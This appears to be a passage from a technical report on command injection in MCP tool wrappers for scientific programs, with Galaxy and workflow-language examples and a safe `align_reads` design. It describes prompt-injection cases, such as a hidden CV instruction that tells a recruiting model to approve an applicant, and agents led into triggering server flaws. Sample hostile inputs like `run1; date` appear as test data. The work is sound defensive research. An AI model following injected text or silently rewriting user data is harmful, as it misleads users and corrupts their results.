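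Finally, the model can make a mistake. Models are trained on many shell commands, so one might put quotation marks around a label because people do so at a terminal. If the wrapper passes an argument vector, those marks become part of the sample's name. Or suppose `demoalign` has an option `--threads` for using several processors, and the model writes `liver7 --threads 8` as the label. If the wrapper pastes the label into a command string, the option takes effect and the run finishes sooner. This is an injection by the parse-tree definition, but probably nobody will notice until another value causes a problem.

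### The confused deputy

A file name can cause harm even when every program reads it correctly. Hardy (1988) describes the classic case in *The Confused Deputy*, a slightly altered account of events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the records.

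A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In Hardy's example, the compiler had permission to change the billing file, but the customer did not. The compiler had both its own permissions and the customer's, and no way to specify which the operating system should apply.

Hardy doubts that checking names in the compiler would have solved the problem. Customers sometimes had good reasons to send output to another directory, and Tymshare could add new sensitive files at any time. The company added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name.

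The vector version of `align_reads` already does something similar. It opens `aligned.sam` itself and gives `demoalign` the open file, so `demoalign` never has to interpret an output filename. If the wrapper's author added an `output` parameter, the wrapper itself would open whatever file the model named, with the server's permissions. It could then overwrite another researcher's results, even though no value had changed the structure of a command.

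The model is also a deputy, because it acts with the user's authority while reading text from people who don't have it, such as whoever wrote the project files in the Git server flaw.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that security specialists often misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, a problem they know how to solve.

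The solution for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The application sends the database a command with placeholders and supplies the values separately, so the database never parses a value as part of the command. Similarly, an argument vector passes a value to a program without the shell parsing it, although the program may still parse the value as an option.

A language model has no such separation. It receives instructions and data as a single sequence and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications. An applicant can hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may follow it. Developers can mark the data, try to detect attacks, or train models to give priority to the real instructions. These measures make an attack harder, but David C thinks prompt injection may never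 be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

A model that predicts tokens can still learn to tell instructions from data in most cases, and training can improve this. But nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that it will ignore every instruction in every document, whereas a programmer can read a few lines of code and confirm that a database receives its values separately from the query. The developer of `align_reads` can guarantee that the label `run1; date` won't run the `date` command, but not that the model will choose the label the user wanted.

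David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting what it can do with safeguards that don't depend on a model. A discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista offers a simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Following this rule strictly would greatly restrict agents in science, where almost every analysis reads outside data. After opening a stranger's dataset, an agent could no longer use any tool that the agent's owner wouldn't let the stranger use. The rule is less restrictive if the tools are narrow, because a laboratory might let a stranger align reads but not run arbitrary commands.

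### Counting the flaws

Several studies in 2026 counted security flaws in MCP servers. Sun and colleagues examined 39,884 public GitHub repositories written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They looked for command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery. In path traversal, an input value leads the server to a file outside the permitted directory. In server-side request forgery, an input value makes the server contact a network address that it shouldn't.

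Sun and colleagues' system, VIPER-MCP, first traces tool parameters through the source code to find any that reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs a shell command, without an adequate check. It then starts the server, connects an agent and sends it requests. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only if the agent called the intended tool, the hostile value reached the function and the result was observable. They confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws.

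They don't break down all 106 flaws by class. Of the 66 they list with official identifiers, 34 (52%) are command injections. The share among all 106 could be from 32% to 70%, depending on the 40 flaws they don't list. One of the command injections is in a server for GROMACS and VMD, a program for viewing molecules. The path traversals include flaws in a server for MATLAB and in one for bioinformatics tools.

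Dividing 106 by 39,884 gives about 0.3%, but that isn't the proportion of servers with such flaws. The total is a floor, for several reasons:

- VIPER-MCP doesn't look for argument injection, SQL injection or values that become source code.
- It doesn't count tools whose purpose is to run any command.
- It can't fully test a server that depends on an outside service it can't reach.
- It missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws, and this test was easier than it looks. VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130. If all ten misses were among the other 63, it missed 16% of those.

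The count of 39,884 repositories also doesn't measure how many servers are in use. Some may have no users, while bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer and had one of the command injections, has about 11,000 stars on GitHub.

Command injection is about as common among flaws that were already public. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 flaws in 45 servers from the US National Vulnerability Database and from the advisories and issue pages of 100 popular projects. Of these, 27 were command injection and nine were path traversal. Forty of the flaws took effect when an agent called a tool, and the other 13 when the server registered its tools.

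*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) started from 119 public records and kept 24, excluding the others mainly because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control. Seven of the 24 were command injections, and 18 involved poor input validation. The share of command injections is smaller partly because more than half of the 24 flaws were in clients and development libraries, not servers. The share also depends on how flaws are classified, since the paper counts the Git server flaw as command injection although the server started `git` without a shell.

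Both studies drew on public records up to February 2026 and probably include many of the same flaws, so they don't independently confirm each other. Public records also reflect which projects researchers chose to examine.

In July 2026, Padilla found 640 servers running on the internet and tested 414 of them by calling their tools directly, with no model involved (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). The tests flagged 38 servers, or 9%, for command injection, a category that included SQL injection. The signals were indirect, such as an unusual delay or a change in response size, and Padilla describes the counts as estimates. After checking findings of all kinds by hand, not just command injection, Padilla filed 68 advisories.

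On the 640 servers, Padilla also found 687 tools that were advertised as running shell commands and required no authentication. An attacker can misuse such a tool without an injection. These results don't apply to servers that communicate through stdio, which outsiders can't reach over the network. They also go out of date quickly, since 193 of the 464 servers found on 21 July were gone three days later.

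*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with at least one weakness in 191 of 222 popular Python servers, or 86%. The study counted alerts from source-code analysis tools, in 51 classes, without confirming that anyone could exploit them. Missing authorisation was the most common class, and command injection was not among the top five. The 86% and 0.3% figures differ largely because the two studies counted different things.

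Kumar and colleagues also give each class a risk score based on general catalogue data. The weakness that corresponds to a confused deputy scores only 5 out of 100, but they acknowledge that the actual risk depends on what a particular server can reach.

None of these studies measured how often an ordinary file name or a model's own mistake causes an injection, so they are of little use for estimating the risk in a laboratory that has no attackers but many oddly named samples.

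### Models that rewrite suspicious values

A model may protect an unsafe wrapper by refusing to pass on a strange value or by changing it. Sun and colleagues saw this often. Agents escaped quotation marks, removed semicolons or replaced the whole value with an ordinary file name. Where a server expected a number in a web address, the agent replaced the value with a number. This delayed the attacks but didn't stop them. In the two cases that Sun and colleagues describe in detail, VIPER-MCP confirmed the flaws in the fifth and eighth rounds of requests.

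Changing the agent's model made little difference. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests, agents based on five different models triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the five, refused nearly every time Sun and colleagues asked it to write an attack, but as the agent it still triggered flaws in 83 servers. A model that recognises an attack when asked to write one may not recognise the same attack inside a plausible task. All five models are smaller or older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, which might catch more attacks.

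The model also can't reliably judge whether a value is safe, because it receives the tool's description and parameters but not the wrapper's code. The two versions of `align_reads` have the same tool schema, but the label `patient's liver` is safe in the vector version and causes a syntax error in the pasted version. Sun and colleagues tested a Cisco scanner that used a language model to judge servers mainly by their descriptions. The scanner missed 95 of the 130 vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged 32 of 130 harmless ones.

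When a model rewrites a value, it silently sanitises the input and can corrupt scientific data just as a character filter can. For example, it might remove an apostrophe that belongs in the name of a DNA region, such as `5' UTR`.

Rewriting can also hide a flaw from the wrapper's author. Someone who tests `align_reads` by chatting with an agent may never see a semicolon reach the wrapper, and may conclude that the wrapper handles semicolons correctly. A better test calls the wrapper's function directly with the label `run1; date` and checks that `date` doesn't run.

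David C expects attackers to need several tries and advises developers to log tool calls and investigate the ones that fail. VIPER-MCP's repeated rounds support this advice, because a server's log would have contained several odd calls before the one that worked.

### Warnings in tool descriptions

Shi and colleagues tried to make the model a better safeguard. They collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools and found only 7% contained any security guidance. Their system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's description and parameters to estimate what could go wrong. It then adds a warning to the description, naming the risky parameters and the kinds of request to reject. Before each call, SpellSmith prompts the model in a separate step to review the user's intent, the chosen tool and the parameter values.

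They tested SpellSmith on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, with 792 malicious prompts based on the known flaws. The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded at least once:

| Warning in the description | Without the review step | With the review step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning about this type of flaw | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
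| Warning that SpellSmith chose | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The lowest figure, 0.13%, is one prompt out of 792. The review step accounts for most of the improvement, since it reduced the success rate to 3.16% even when used without a warning.

Warning the model about a flaw that the tool didn't have worked almost as well as warning it about the flaw it did have. This suggests that the warnings mostly make the model generally more cautious, in which case it may also refuse legitimate calls. Shi and colleagues report no test of legitimate calls, and a model that refused every call would score 0% in their table. A scientist would want to know how often SpellSmith blocks legitimate input, such as a sample label that contains an apostrophe.

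Shi and colleagues argue that warnings take less work than repairs. On average, the repairs they studied changed 204 lines and took developers 37 days. Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable. Warnings also work when the user of a server can't change its code.

A warning affects only a model that reads and follows it. The flawed code stays in the server, and any other caller can still reach it, as Padilla's tests did without a model. The warning is also only text in the model's input, alongside whatever an attacker has written. An argument vector, by contrast, keeps `run1; date` in one string regardless of who makes the call or what the model has read.

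A low success rate also matters less if an attacker can keep trying. With SpellSmith, 0.04% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have a 33% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 98% chance in 10,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because a prompt that fails once will often fail again. But the 792 prompts were fixed, while a real attacker can change a prompt after each failure, as VIPER-MCP did.

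SpellSmith is most useful where nobody can repair the server soon. While it looks for a replacement, a laboratory that depends on an abandoned server could add the warnings and the review step, and restrict the files and networks the server can reach.

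## How scientific programs are wrapped, by hand and by machine

A few lines of code in a wrapper determine whether the label `run1; date` does any harm. Scientists were writing such code long before agents existed, mostly for web platforms and workflow systems, and language models now write much of it.

### How Galaxy builds a command

Galaxy, the web platform for scientific programs, shows its users a form for each program. Behind the form is a wrapper, an XML file that declares the program's parameters and contains a template for its command. A wrapper for `demoalign` might include this:

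```xml
<command>
  demoalign --label '$label' '$reference' '$reads' > '$output'
</command>
<inputs>
  <param name="label" type="text"/>
  <param name="reference" type="data" format="fasta"/>
  <param name="reads" type="data" format="fastq"/>
</inputs>
```

When a user submits the form, Galaxy takes these steps:

1. It checks the values against any rules in the wrapper and rejects the form if a value breaks one.
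2. It fills in the template on the Galaxy server, replacing each name that begins with a dollar sign with its value.
3. It saves the result as a shell script.
4. It starts the job, often in a container or on another computer, and a shell runs the script.

Galaxy therefore builds commands by pasting, like the first version of `align_reads`. Authors can use `>` and pipes freely, but they must handle quoting themselves. The Galaxy IUC, a volunteer group that maintains and reviews shared wrappers, tells authors to put single quotes around every value that varies.

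The single quotation marks around `$label` may look wrong to someone who writes shell scripts. In `align.sh`, the Slurm job script, `"$1"` needed double quotation marks so that the shell would replace it with the label. In a Galaxy template, `$label` is a variable in Cheetah, Galaxy's template language, which replaces it before the shell starts. The label therefore becomes part of the script's text, where only single quotation marks would stop a command substitution such as `$(date)`.

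### Quoting, sanitising and validation

A Galaxy wrapper can use all three controls on the same label, each at a different time:

| Control | When it acts | Effect on an unsuitable label | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Before the job starts | Galaxy rejects it and can explain why | The rule covers only part of the label |
| Sanitising | While Galaxy fills in the template | Galaxy replaces some characters | The label changes, or a permitted character means something to the shell |
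| Quoting | When the shell reads the script | The program receives it unchanged | The label contains a quotation mark, or another interpreter reads it later |

Quoting is still needed with Galaxy's default sanitiser, because the sanitiser permits several characters that a shell treats specially, such as parentheses and the asterisk. The quoting also depends on the sanitiser, because the apostrophe in a value like `patient's liver` would close the quotation early. Galaxy replaces the apostrophe with `__sq__`, which makes the command safe but changes the sample's name to `patient__sq__s liver`.

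An author who wants to keep apostrophes, as in `5' UTR`, can define a custom sanitiser that permits them, but the single quotation marks in the template then no longer protect the command. Galaxy IUC prefers to have Galaxy write such values to a configuration file, for example in JSON, which the program reads as data. The value never enters the script, so it needs no shell quoting and keeps its apostrophe. However, the program must be able to read the file, or the author must write a helper script that can.

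Validation can be weaker than it looks. Suppose an author wants to permit only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a sample name and writes this rule, one of the checklist's examples of a mistake:

```xml
<validator type="regex">[A-Za-z0-9_-]+</validator>
```

The rule accepts `sample;unexpected` because Galaxy only checks whether the beginning of the value matches the pattern, and `sample` does. The corrected pattern, `^[A-Za-z0-9_-]+$`, has to match through to the end. It probably still accepts a line break after the name, because Galaxy is written in Python, where `$` also matches just before a final line break, as described earlier. Single quotation marks in the template would make that line break harmless to the shell, which is a good reason to quote values even after they pass validation.

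The corrected rule also accepts `-h`. Galaxy IUC advises testing wrappers with punctuation, spaces, quotation marks, line breaks and empty values, as well as the default. A leading hyphen would be a useful addition.

### Dataset labels as file names

Some programs name their output after the input file, so authors often want to give a dataset a readable file name. One way is to create a link to the dataset with `ln -s`. The checklist gives this as an example of how not to do it:

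```
ln -s '$input' $input.element_identifier
```

Here `element_identifier` is the dataset's label within a collection. A user may have typed it, or it may come from the name of an uploaded file. Galaxy generally tries to sanitise such labels, but according to the checklist, authors should not rely on this. The label in this line is unquoted. Quoting it would protect the shell command, but a slash in the label could still put the link in another directory.

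A fixed name such as `input.fasta` avoids both problems. If the program needs the label, the template can replace unusual characters with underscores and quote the result:

```
#import re
#set name = re.sub(r'[^A-Za-z0-9_.-]', '_', str($input.element_identifier))
ln -s '$input' '${name}.fasta'
```

This gives `liver 7` and `liver_7` the same file name. In a job that handles both, one sample could take the other's place, so the author should add a unique suffix or stop with an error. The replacement also keeps a leading hyphen, so a dataset labelled `-h` becomes `-h.fasta`, which `ln` or a later program could read as an option. Writing `./` before the name prevents that.

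### The 2025 repair

According to Galaxy IUC, a single change in 2025 repaired 13 wrappers in which Python expressions had bypassed the sanitiser. This happened because Galaxy passes each value to a template inside a Python object and sanitises the text when Cheetah converts the object to a string. If the wrapper's author calls a method on the object first, the result may be ordinary text that Galaxy no longer sanitises.

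For example, a wrapper might accept several labels separated by commas and loop over `$labels.split(',')`. The fix was `str($labels).split(',')`, which sanitises the text before splitting it. The wrapper's author still has to quote each label afterwards.

Perl's taint mode would have kept track of the labels here. In Galaxy, one call to `split` could remove the protection, and the wrapper would still work with ordinary labels. Galaxy IUC nevertheless advises against adding `str` everywhere. Galaxy should sanitise a value exactly once, for the place where it will be used. For example, a label in a JSON file may legitimately contain characters that would be dangerous in a script.

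### Code that runs before the container starts

A Cheetah template can contain Python code as well as variable names. Galaxy runs this code on its own server, with its own privileges, while it fills in the template and before the job's container starts. The code can therefore open any file or launch any program that the Galaxy process can, and restrictions on the container don't prevent this.

The checklist therefore forbids templates from reading server files, starting programs, contacting the network or querying Galaxy's internal objects. Authors should move that work into the job. The rule also helps jobs that run on other computers, where the server's files may not be available.

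Template code normally comes from a wrapper's author, and an administrator decides whether to install the wrapper. A Galaxy server therefore can't let any user submit wrappers in this format as ordinary jobs. Wrappers written by agents need the same caution. If an administrator installed one without reading it, its template code would run outside any container, even if the job itself ran inside one.

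### Defaults in three workflow languages

Researchers also combine programs in workflow languages, which describe an analysis as a series of steps. The Common Workflow Language (CWL), Nextflow and Snakemake are widely used in biology, and they differ in how they use the shell.

A CWL file lists the program and its arguments as separate items:

```yaml
baseCommand: demoalign
inputs:
  label:
    type: string
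    inputBinding: { prefix: "--label=", separate: false }
  reference:
    type: File
    inputBinding: { position: 1 }
  reads:
    type: File
    inputBinding: { position: 2 }
stdout: aligned.sam
```

The workflow runner turns these items into an argument vector and starts `demoalign` without a shell. It also connects the output file, so the author doesn't need `>`. The setting `separate: false` keeps `--label=` and the label in one string, which prevents a label of `-h` from being read as an option.

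To use a pipe in CWL, an author has to declare `ShellCommandRequirement` in the file. CWL then joins the arguments into a shell command, quoting each one unless the author sets `shellQuote: false` for it. A reviewer can find both exceptions to CWL's defaults by searching for their names.

In Nextflow, a step is usually a short Bash script:

```
script:
"""
demoalign --label '${label}' ${reference} ${reads} > aligned.sam
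"""
```

Nextflow replaces `${label}` before Bash reads the script, much as Galaxy does. But it has no default sanitiser for text values, so the author has to check or quote the label before inserting it.

Snakemake also pastes values into a shell command, but makes them easy to quote. `{params.label}` inserts the label as it is, while `{params.label:q}` quotes it for a Unix shell. Snakemake often takes sample names from file names, and by default it accepts any characters in them. Workflow authors can restrict the names with the `wildcard_constraints` setting.

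| System | How a step normally starts | Who quotes |
|---|---|---|
| CWL | Argument vector, without a shell | No quoting needed; if the author requests a shell, CWL quotes by default |
| Galaxy | Shell script made from a template | The author, with help from a default sanitiser |
| Nextflow | Bash script | The author |
| Snakemake | Shell command | The author, by adding `:q` |

CWL has the safest default, but even a simple pipeline takes more text to describe in it. Nextflow and Snakemake let scientists paste in a command that already works at the terminal, including its pipes. That was reasonable when the workflow's author ran it on their own samples, because a strange label usually caused an error or a wrong result, not an attack. It is riskier when an agent fills in the sample names from a dataset it has just downloaded.

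### Wrappers made from manuals

Writing wrappers by hand is slow, and there are thousands of programs to wrap. Widjaja, Chen and Zhou (2025), in *BioinfoMCP*, describe a converter that uses a language model to write them:

1. The converter extracts the text of a program's manual from a PDF, or runs the program with `--help` and collects the output.
2. It sends this text to a model, with instructions to write an MCP server in Python.
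3. It looks for code in the reply and checks it for syntax errors. If there is no code, or the code has an error, the model tries again.
4. It packages the server in a container.

Widjaja and colleagues converted 38 tools, including BWA and SAMtools, into servers and tried them in three agents. They report that 94.7% worked, which is 36 of the 38. To pass the individual test, a server had to run without errors of its own and produce the output expected from running the program by hand. The average conversion took 40 seconds. For FastQC, a program that checks the quality of sequencing data, GPT-4.1-mini wrote an 88-line server for about one cent.

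Tests like this can't reveal command injection if they use only ordinary values. With the label `liver7`, both versions of `align_reads` produce the same alignment. The servers also return the command they ran as a single line of text, but this doesn't reveal how they started the program, because a server can join an argument vector into a line for display.

A sample request for Cutadapt, which trims unwanted sequences from reads, gives the number of processors as a number but the minimum read length as text, `"20"`. Text is a reasonable choice because Cutadapt accepts two lengths joined by a colon when reads come in pairs. But a text parameter accepts anything unless the server adds its own check. An author who knew the program could write a check that allows only one or two whole numbers, but a model working from a manual may omit it.

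The container limits the damage from a mistake. In the suggested settings, it can reach only one data folder on the user's computer, although an injected command could still alter everything in that folder. Widjaja and colleagues also give settings for running a server without a container, where an injected command would have the user's permissions.

Several of the same researchers later extended the method for BioManus, a biomedical agent. In *Beyond Prompt-Based Planning*, Chen, Widjaja and colleagues (2026) report 910 servers with 3,500 tools. They compared their converter with simply asking a model for a server, in 3,041 pairs of attempts. The converter's output had a valid MCP interface 99.4% of the time, against 77.3% for the model's. This measures whether an agent can call the tools, not whether the tools handle values safely.

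Chen and colleagues publish a summary of the instructions given to the model. The model must write one function for each subcommand, give every parameter a type, check values and file paths, and start the program with `subprocess.run(..., check=True)`, which raises an error if the program fails. These requirements are sensible, and some would prevent injection through numeric parameters. But the summary doesn't mention shells or argument lists, and `subprocess.run` can take a command either as a string for the shell or as a list of arguments.

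A model could end up with the unsafe form while fixing an error. If it writes the command as one string without `shell=True`, Python on Linux treats the entire string as the program's name and raises an error. The model can fix this by splitting the string into a list or by adding `shell=True`. Either change removes the error, and both would pass the converter's checks of Python syntax and the MCP interface.

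### Wrappers made from source code

ToolRosella, from Di and colleagues, works from source code instead of a manual. It downloads a repository, looks for functions an agent could use, installs the required software and has a model write an MCP server around them. It then tests the server, and if a test fails, a model diagnoses the error and revises the code, for up to three rounds.

The researchers tried to convert 122 GitHub repositories from 35 scientific subdisciplines into servers. They counted a conversion as successful if the server offered at least three tools that an agent could call and that returned valid output.

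| Method | Repositories converted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in a single attempt | 10 | 8.2% |
| ToolRosella before repair | 41 | 33.6% |
| ToolRosella after repair | 75 | 61.5% |
| Engineers assisted by GPT-5.3-Codex | 110 | 90.2% |

ToolRosella took about 7 minutes per repository, compared with about 32 for the engineers, but it was less reliable. Of its 81 initial failures, 61 came from missing packages and other problems with the software environment.

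Di and colleagues then assembled 1,580 tools from all 122 repositories. Engineers completed the ones that ToolRosella could not, so the total doesn't measure automatic conversion alone. An agent with the full set completed an average of 84.0% of the test tasks, as judged by another language model, with humans reviewing unclear cases.

The paper discusses the risk of command injection in scientific repositories, which often depend on legacy scripts, shell utilities and command-line programs. A loosely checked value can therefore reach code that executes commands. As a safeguard, the paper proposes a wrapper that validates inputs so that values "cannot alter the structure of executed commands". Su and Wassermann's definition requires essentially the same property.

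However, the ToolRosella paper presents this as a design aim and acknowledges that the risks were not systematically evaluated. The tests established that the tools worked, but the paper notes that a working tool may still run unsafe commands or reach files it shouldn't. ToolRosella also does not select repositories for security. It ranks candidates mainly by popularity, then considers whether the code is complete and relevant to the task.

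ToolRosella currently handles only Python repositories. This avoids part of the problem, because a wrapper can call a Python function directly without building a command. But the function may run a shell command itself, and the tool schema would not show this. Calling a function directly can also bypass checks. Many Python programs restrict option values in the code that reads the command line, for instance to a list of permitted methods, and a wrapper that skips this code has to repeat the restriction.

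Di and colleagues propose compiling each C or C++ program, or finding its executable, and wrapping it as a command-line tool. Every wrapper would then have to build a command, so the model's choice between a pasted string and an argument vector would matter much more than it does now.

### What code-writing models tend to produce

The best evidence about that choice comes from web applications. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BAXBENCH*, had 11 models write complete server programs, some of which were wrappers for older tools. One converted images with ImageMagick, another joined PDF files with `pdfunite`, and a third extracted their text with `pdftotext`. The researchers ran functional tests and then attacked each program. They tested for command injection in five tasks, and the table shows how often the attacks succeeded against programs that had passed the functional tests:

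| Model | No security reminder | General reminder | Reminder naming the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Vero and colleagues generated only one program per task for o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Command injection was possible in at most 70 programs per model, so a rate of 7% is no more than five programs. The rates are also minimums, because the attacks may have missed some flaws.

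Vulnerability varied widely by task. Attacks succeeded against 37% of the programs that monitored running processes and 10% of the image converters, but almost none of the PDF tools. The PDF tools may have been easier to write safely because a server can choose its own names for uploaded files. Most scientific wrappers also have text parameters whose values the server can't choose, such as labels, genome regions and filter expressions.

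The rate of command injection also varied by programming language, from none of the Go programs to 1% to 5% of the Python programs, depending on the web framework, 15% to 19% of the JavaScript programs and 27% of the Ruby programs. A likely reason is that Go's standard function for launching programs takes the arguments separately, while a common JavaScript function, `exec`, takes a single string and passes it to a shell. The Python figures are the most relevant because the converters described above produce Python.

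These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better. But wrappers remain in use after the models that wrote them are obsolete, and people converting hundreds of programs have a reason to choose a cheap model. Widjaja and colleagues favoured GPT-4.1-mini partly for its price.

More recent work also implies that models continued to write code vulnerable to command injection. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that refinement reduced command injection by 82% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 89% for o4-mini, so both models produced the flaw before refinement and still sometimes produced it afterward.

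Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, tried to steer five small open models of up to 8 billion parameters away from writing insecure code. In their command injection example, the system made the model less likely to write the `f` that begins a Python string with values pasted into it, as in the first version of `align_reads`. It also made the model more likely to write `subprocess` and the closing bracket of a list.

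Those are useful but unreliable hints. The safe way to pass a label to `demoalign`, `f"--label={label}"`, also uses an f-string, and `subprocess` is unsafe when it runs with `shell=True` and a value pasted into the command. The steering also lowered one model's score on a general programming test. Seed-Coder-8B had a success rate of 79.6% after retraining alone but 72.1% with the steering added.

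If command injection affected 1% of BioManus's 3,500 tools, 35 would be vulnerable, and at 5%, 175 would be. These figures illustrate scale and are not estimates, because the tasks and models differ from those in the web tests. The flaws might also be very unevenly spread, because a converter gives the model the same instructions for every program. An unsafe coding pattern could therefore recur in hundreds of servers, or a safe one could protect nearly all of them.

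This also makes some mistakes easy to correct. The converter's instructions could require an argument list and forbid `shell=True`, and the step that checks for syntax errors could reject code that breaks either rule. Neither change would catch a label of `-h` or a LAMMPS script with a `shell` line. Catching those requires knowing how the particular program interprets its arguments and files, which may not be in its manual.

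## Validated structured interfaces

If a wrapper's author knows how a program interprets its arguments and files, they can implement most of the repairs described so far in one short function. A validated structured interface is a wrapper that has a fixed command structure, takes typed and checked parameters, and launches the program directly, without a shell. The author chooses the program and the meaning of each argument in advance, and the caller supplies only the values.

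### A safe `align_reads`

The earlier versions of `align_reads` accepted any text for all three parameters. This declaration accepts much less:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reference": { "enum": ["human", "mouse"] },
    "reads": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 40 },
    "label": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9 '_.-]{0,39}$"
    }
  },
  "required": ["reference", "reads", "label"],
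  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The caller picks the reference genome from a list and specifies the reads with an identifier, such as `ds_41c7`, instead of a file path. The server issues this identifier when someone uploads the dataset. The label can have up to 40 characters and must begin with a letter or digit. The last line rejects fields that the author didn't declare.

The wrapper repeats these checks with Pydantic, a Python library that compares data with declared types:

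```python
REFERENCES = {"human": "/srv/refs/human.fa",
              "mouse": "/srv/refs/mouse.fa"}
LABEL = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9 '_.-]{0,39}")

class AlignReads(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid", strict=True)
    reference: Literal["human", "mouse"]
    reads: str
    label: str

def align_reads(arguments, user):
    call = AlignReads.model_validate(arguments)
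    if not LABEL.fullmatch(call.label):
        raise ValueError("label: start with a letter or digit; then "
                         "letters, digits, spaces and '_.- (40 at most)")
    reads_path = find_dataset(call.reads, user)
    folder = tempfile.mkdtemp(dir="/srv/results")
    with open(f"{folder}/aligned.sam", "xb") as output:
        subprocess.run(
            ["/usr/bin/demoalign", f"--label={call.label}",
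             REFERENCES[call.reference], reads_path],
            stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL, stdout=output,
            env={}, check=True)
    return register_result(folder, user)
```

The author also has to write two small functions. `find_dataset` looks up the identifier and returns the file's path only if this user may read it. `register_result` records the new folder and returns an identifier for it. The value of `user` comes from the server's login system, so the model can't set it.

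Every run gets a new folder, so a call can't overwrite earlier results. The label is in the same string as its option, and both paths begin with a slash, so `demoalign` can't parse any of them as a separate option, even if it doesn't support the `--` marker.

The pattern permits the apostrophe in `patient's liver` because no shell will parse it. It rejects the freezer label `-80C`, although that label would be safe in this argument vector. Rejecting it protects the laboratory if a programmer later passes the label as a separate argument, but a laboratory with many such labels could reasonably relax the rule.

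Suppose the agent sends the reference `human`, the reads `ds_41c7` and the label `liver 7`. Pydantic accepts the three fields, the pattern matches the whole label, and the lookup finds the file. The operating system then receives this vector:

```python
["/usr/bin/demoalign", "--label=liver 7",
 "/srv/refs/human.fa", "/srv/data/41c7.fq"]
```

Three other calls each differ from this one in a single respect:

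| Change to the call | Why the wrapper rejects it | What would happen without that check |
|---|---|---|
| The label is `run1; date` | The pattern doesn't permit a semicolon | `demoalign` would receive the whole label as text, and `date` wouldn't run |
| The reference is `/home/ana/ref.fa` | The list contains only `human` and `mouse` | The lookup in `REFERENCES` would fail |
| A fourth field, `options`, contains `--threads 8` | The author didn't declare the field | Pydantic would ignore the field, and the agent might believe that the option had worked |

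Even without the checks, none of these values would have caused an unintended command to run, because the rest of the wrapper prevents it. The checks add a second layer of protection and make failures easier to understand.

The Model Context Protocol treats a rejected value as a tool execution error, which clients should pass to the model so that it can correct the call. The error message should therefore state the rule that the value broke. But if the model changes a sample's name to satisfy the rule without saying so, the wrapper can't detect the change, because the new name is also valid.

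### Four premises

The case for the wrapper's security is a short argument:

1. The wrapper fixes the program and the role of each argument.
2. Every value belongs to a set that the author declared.
3. Each value reaches the program within one argument, and nothing parses it again as a command.
4. The program treats that role as data.

Therefore, no value can change what the computer executes.

The argument needs the declared sets because it is hard to check how a program handles every possible string. Checking 40 characters from a short list is much easier, and checking two fixed file names is easier still. The sets would be unnecessary if the program treated every possible string as data.

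Sun and colleagues observed three main repairs in MCP servers. One replaces a command string pasted together from parts with an argument list, "structurally eliminating the injection vector", and another restricts values to an allowlist. Microsoft's *MCP05*, guidance for people who run tool servers on its Azure cloud service, recommends both and advises against offering a general-purpose command tool. It treats scanning requests for suspicious text only as a supporting measure.

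Each premise can fail in a wrapper that looks structured, and the failures are easy to miss in a review.

### Fields that reopen the command

Aligners often have dozens of options, and declaring them all is tedious, so an author may declare only the common ones and add a text field named `extra_options` for the rest. If the wrapper splits that text into a list and adds it to the argument vector, the caller can use every option the program has, even though no shell is involved. One option that writes to a chosen file, like `--output` in the Git server flaw, would be enough to cause damage. To prevent this, the author has to declare each useful option separately, for example `threads` as a whole number from 1 to 8.

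Undeclared fields can have the same effect. In JSON Schema, an object accepts additional fields unless its author forbids them. For tools without parameters, Model Context Protocol recommends forbidding them explicitly, because a plain object declaration accepts anything. This matters most if a wrapper builds its options in a loop:

```python
vector += [f"--{name}={value}" for name, value in arguments.items()]
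```

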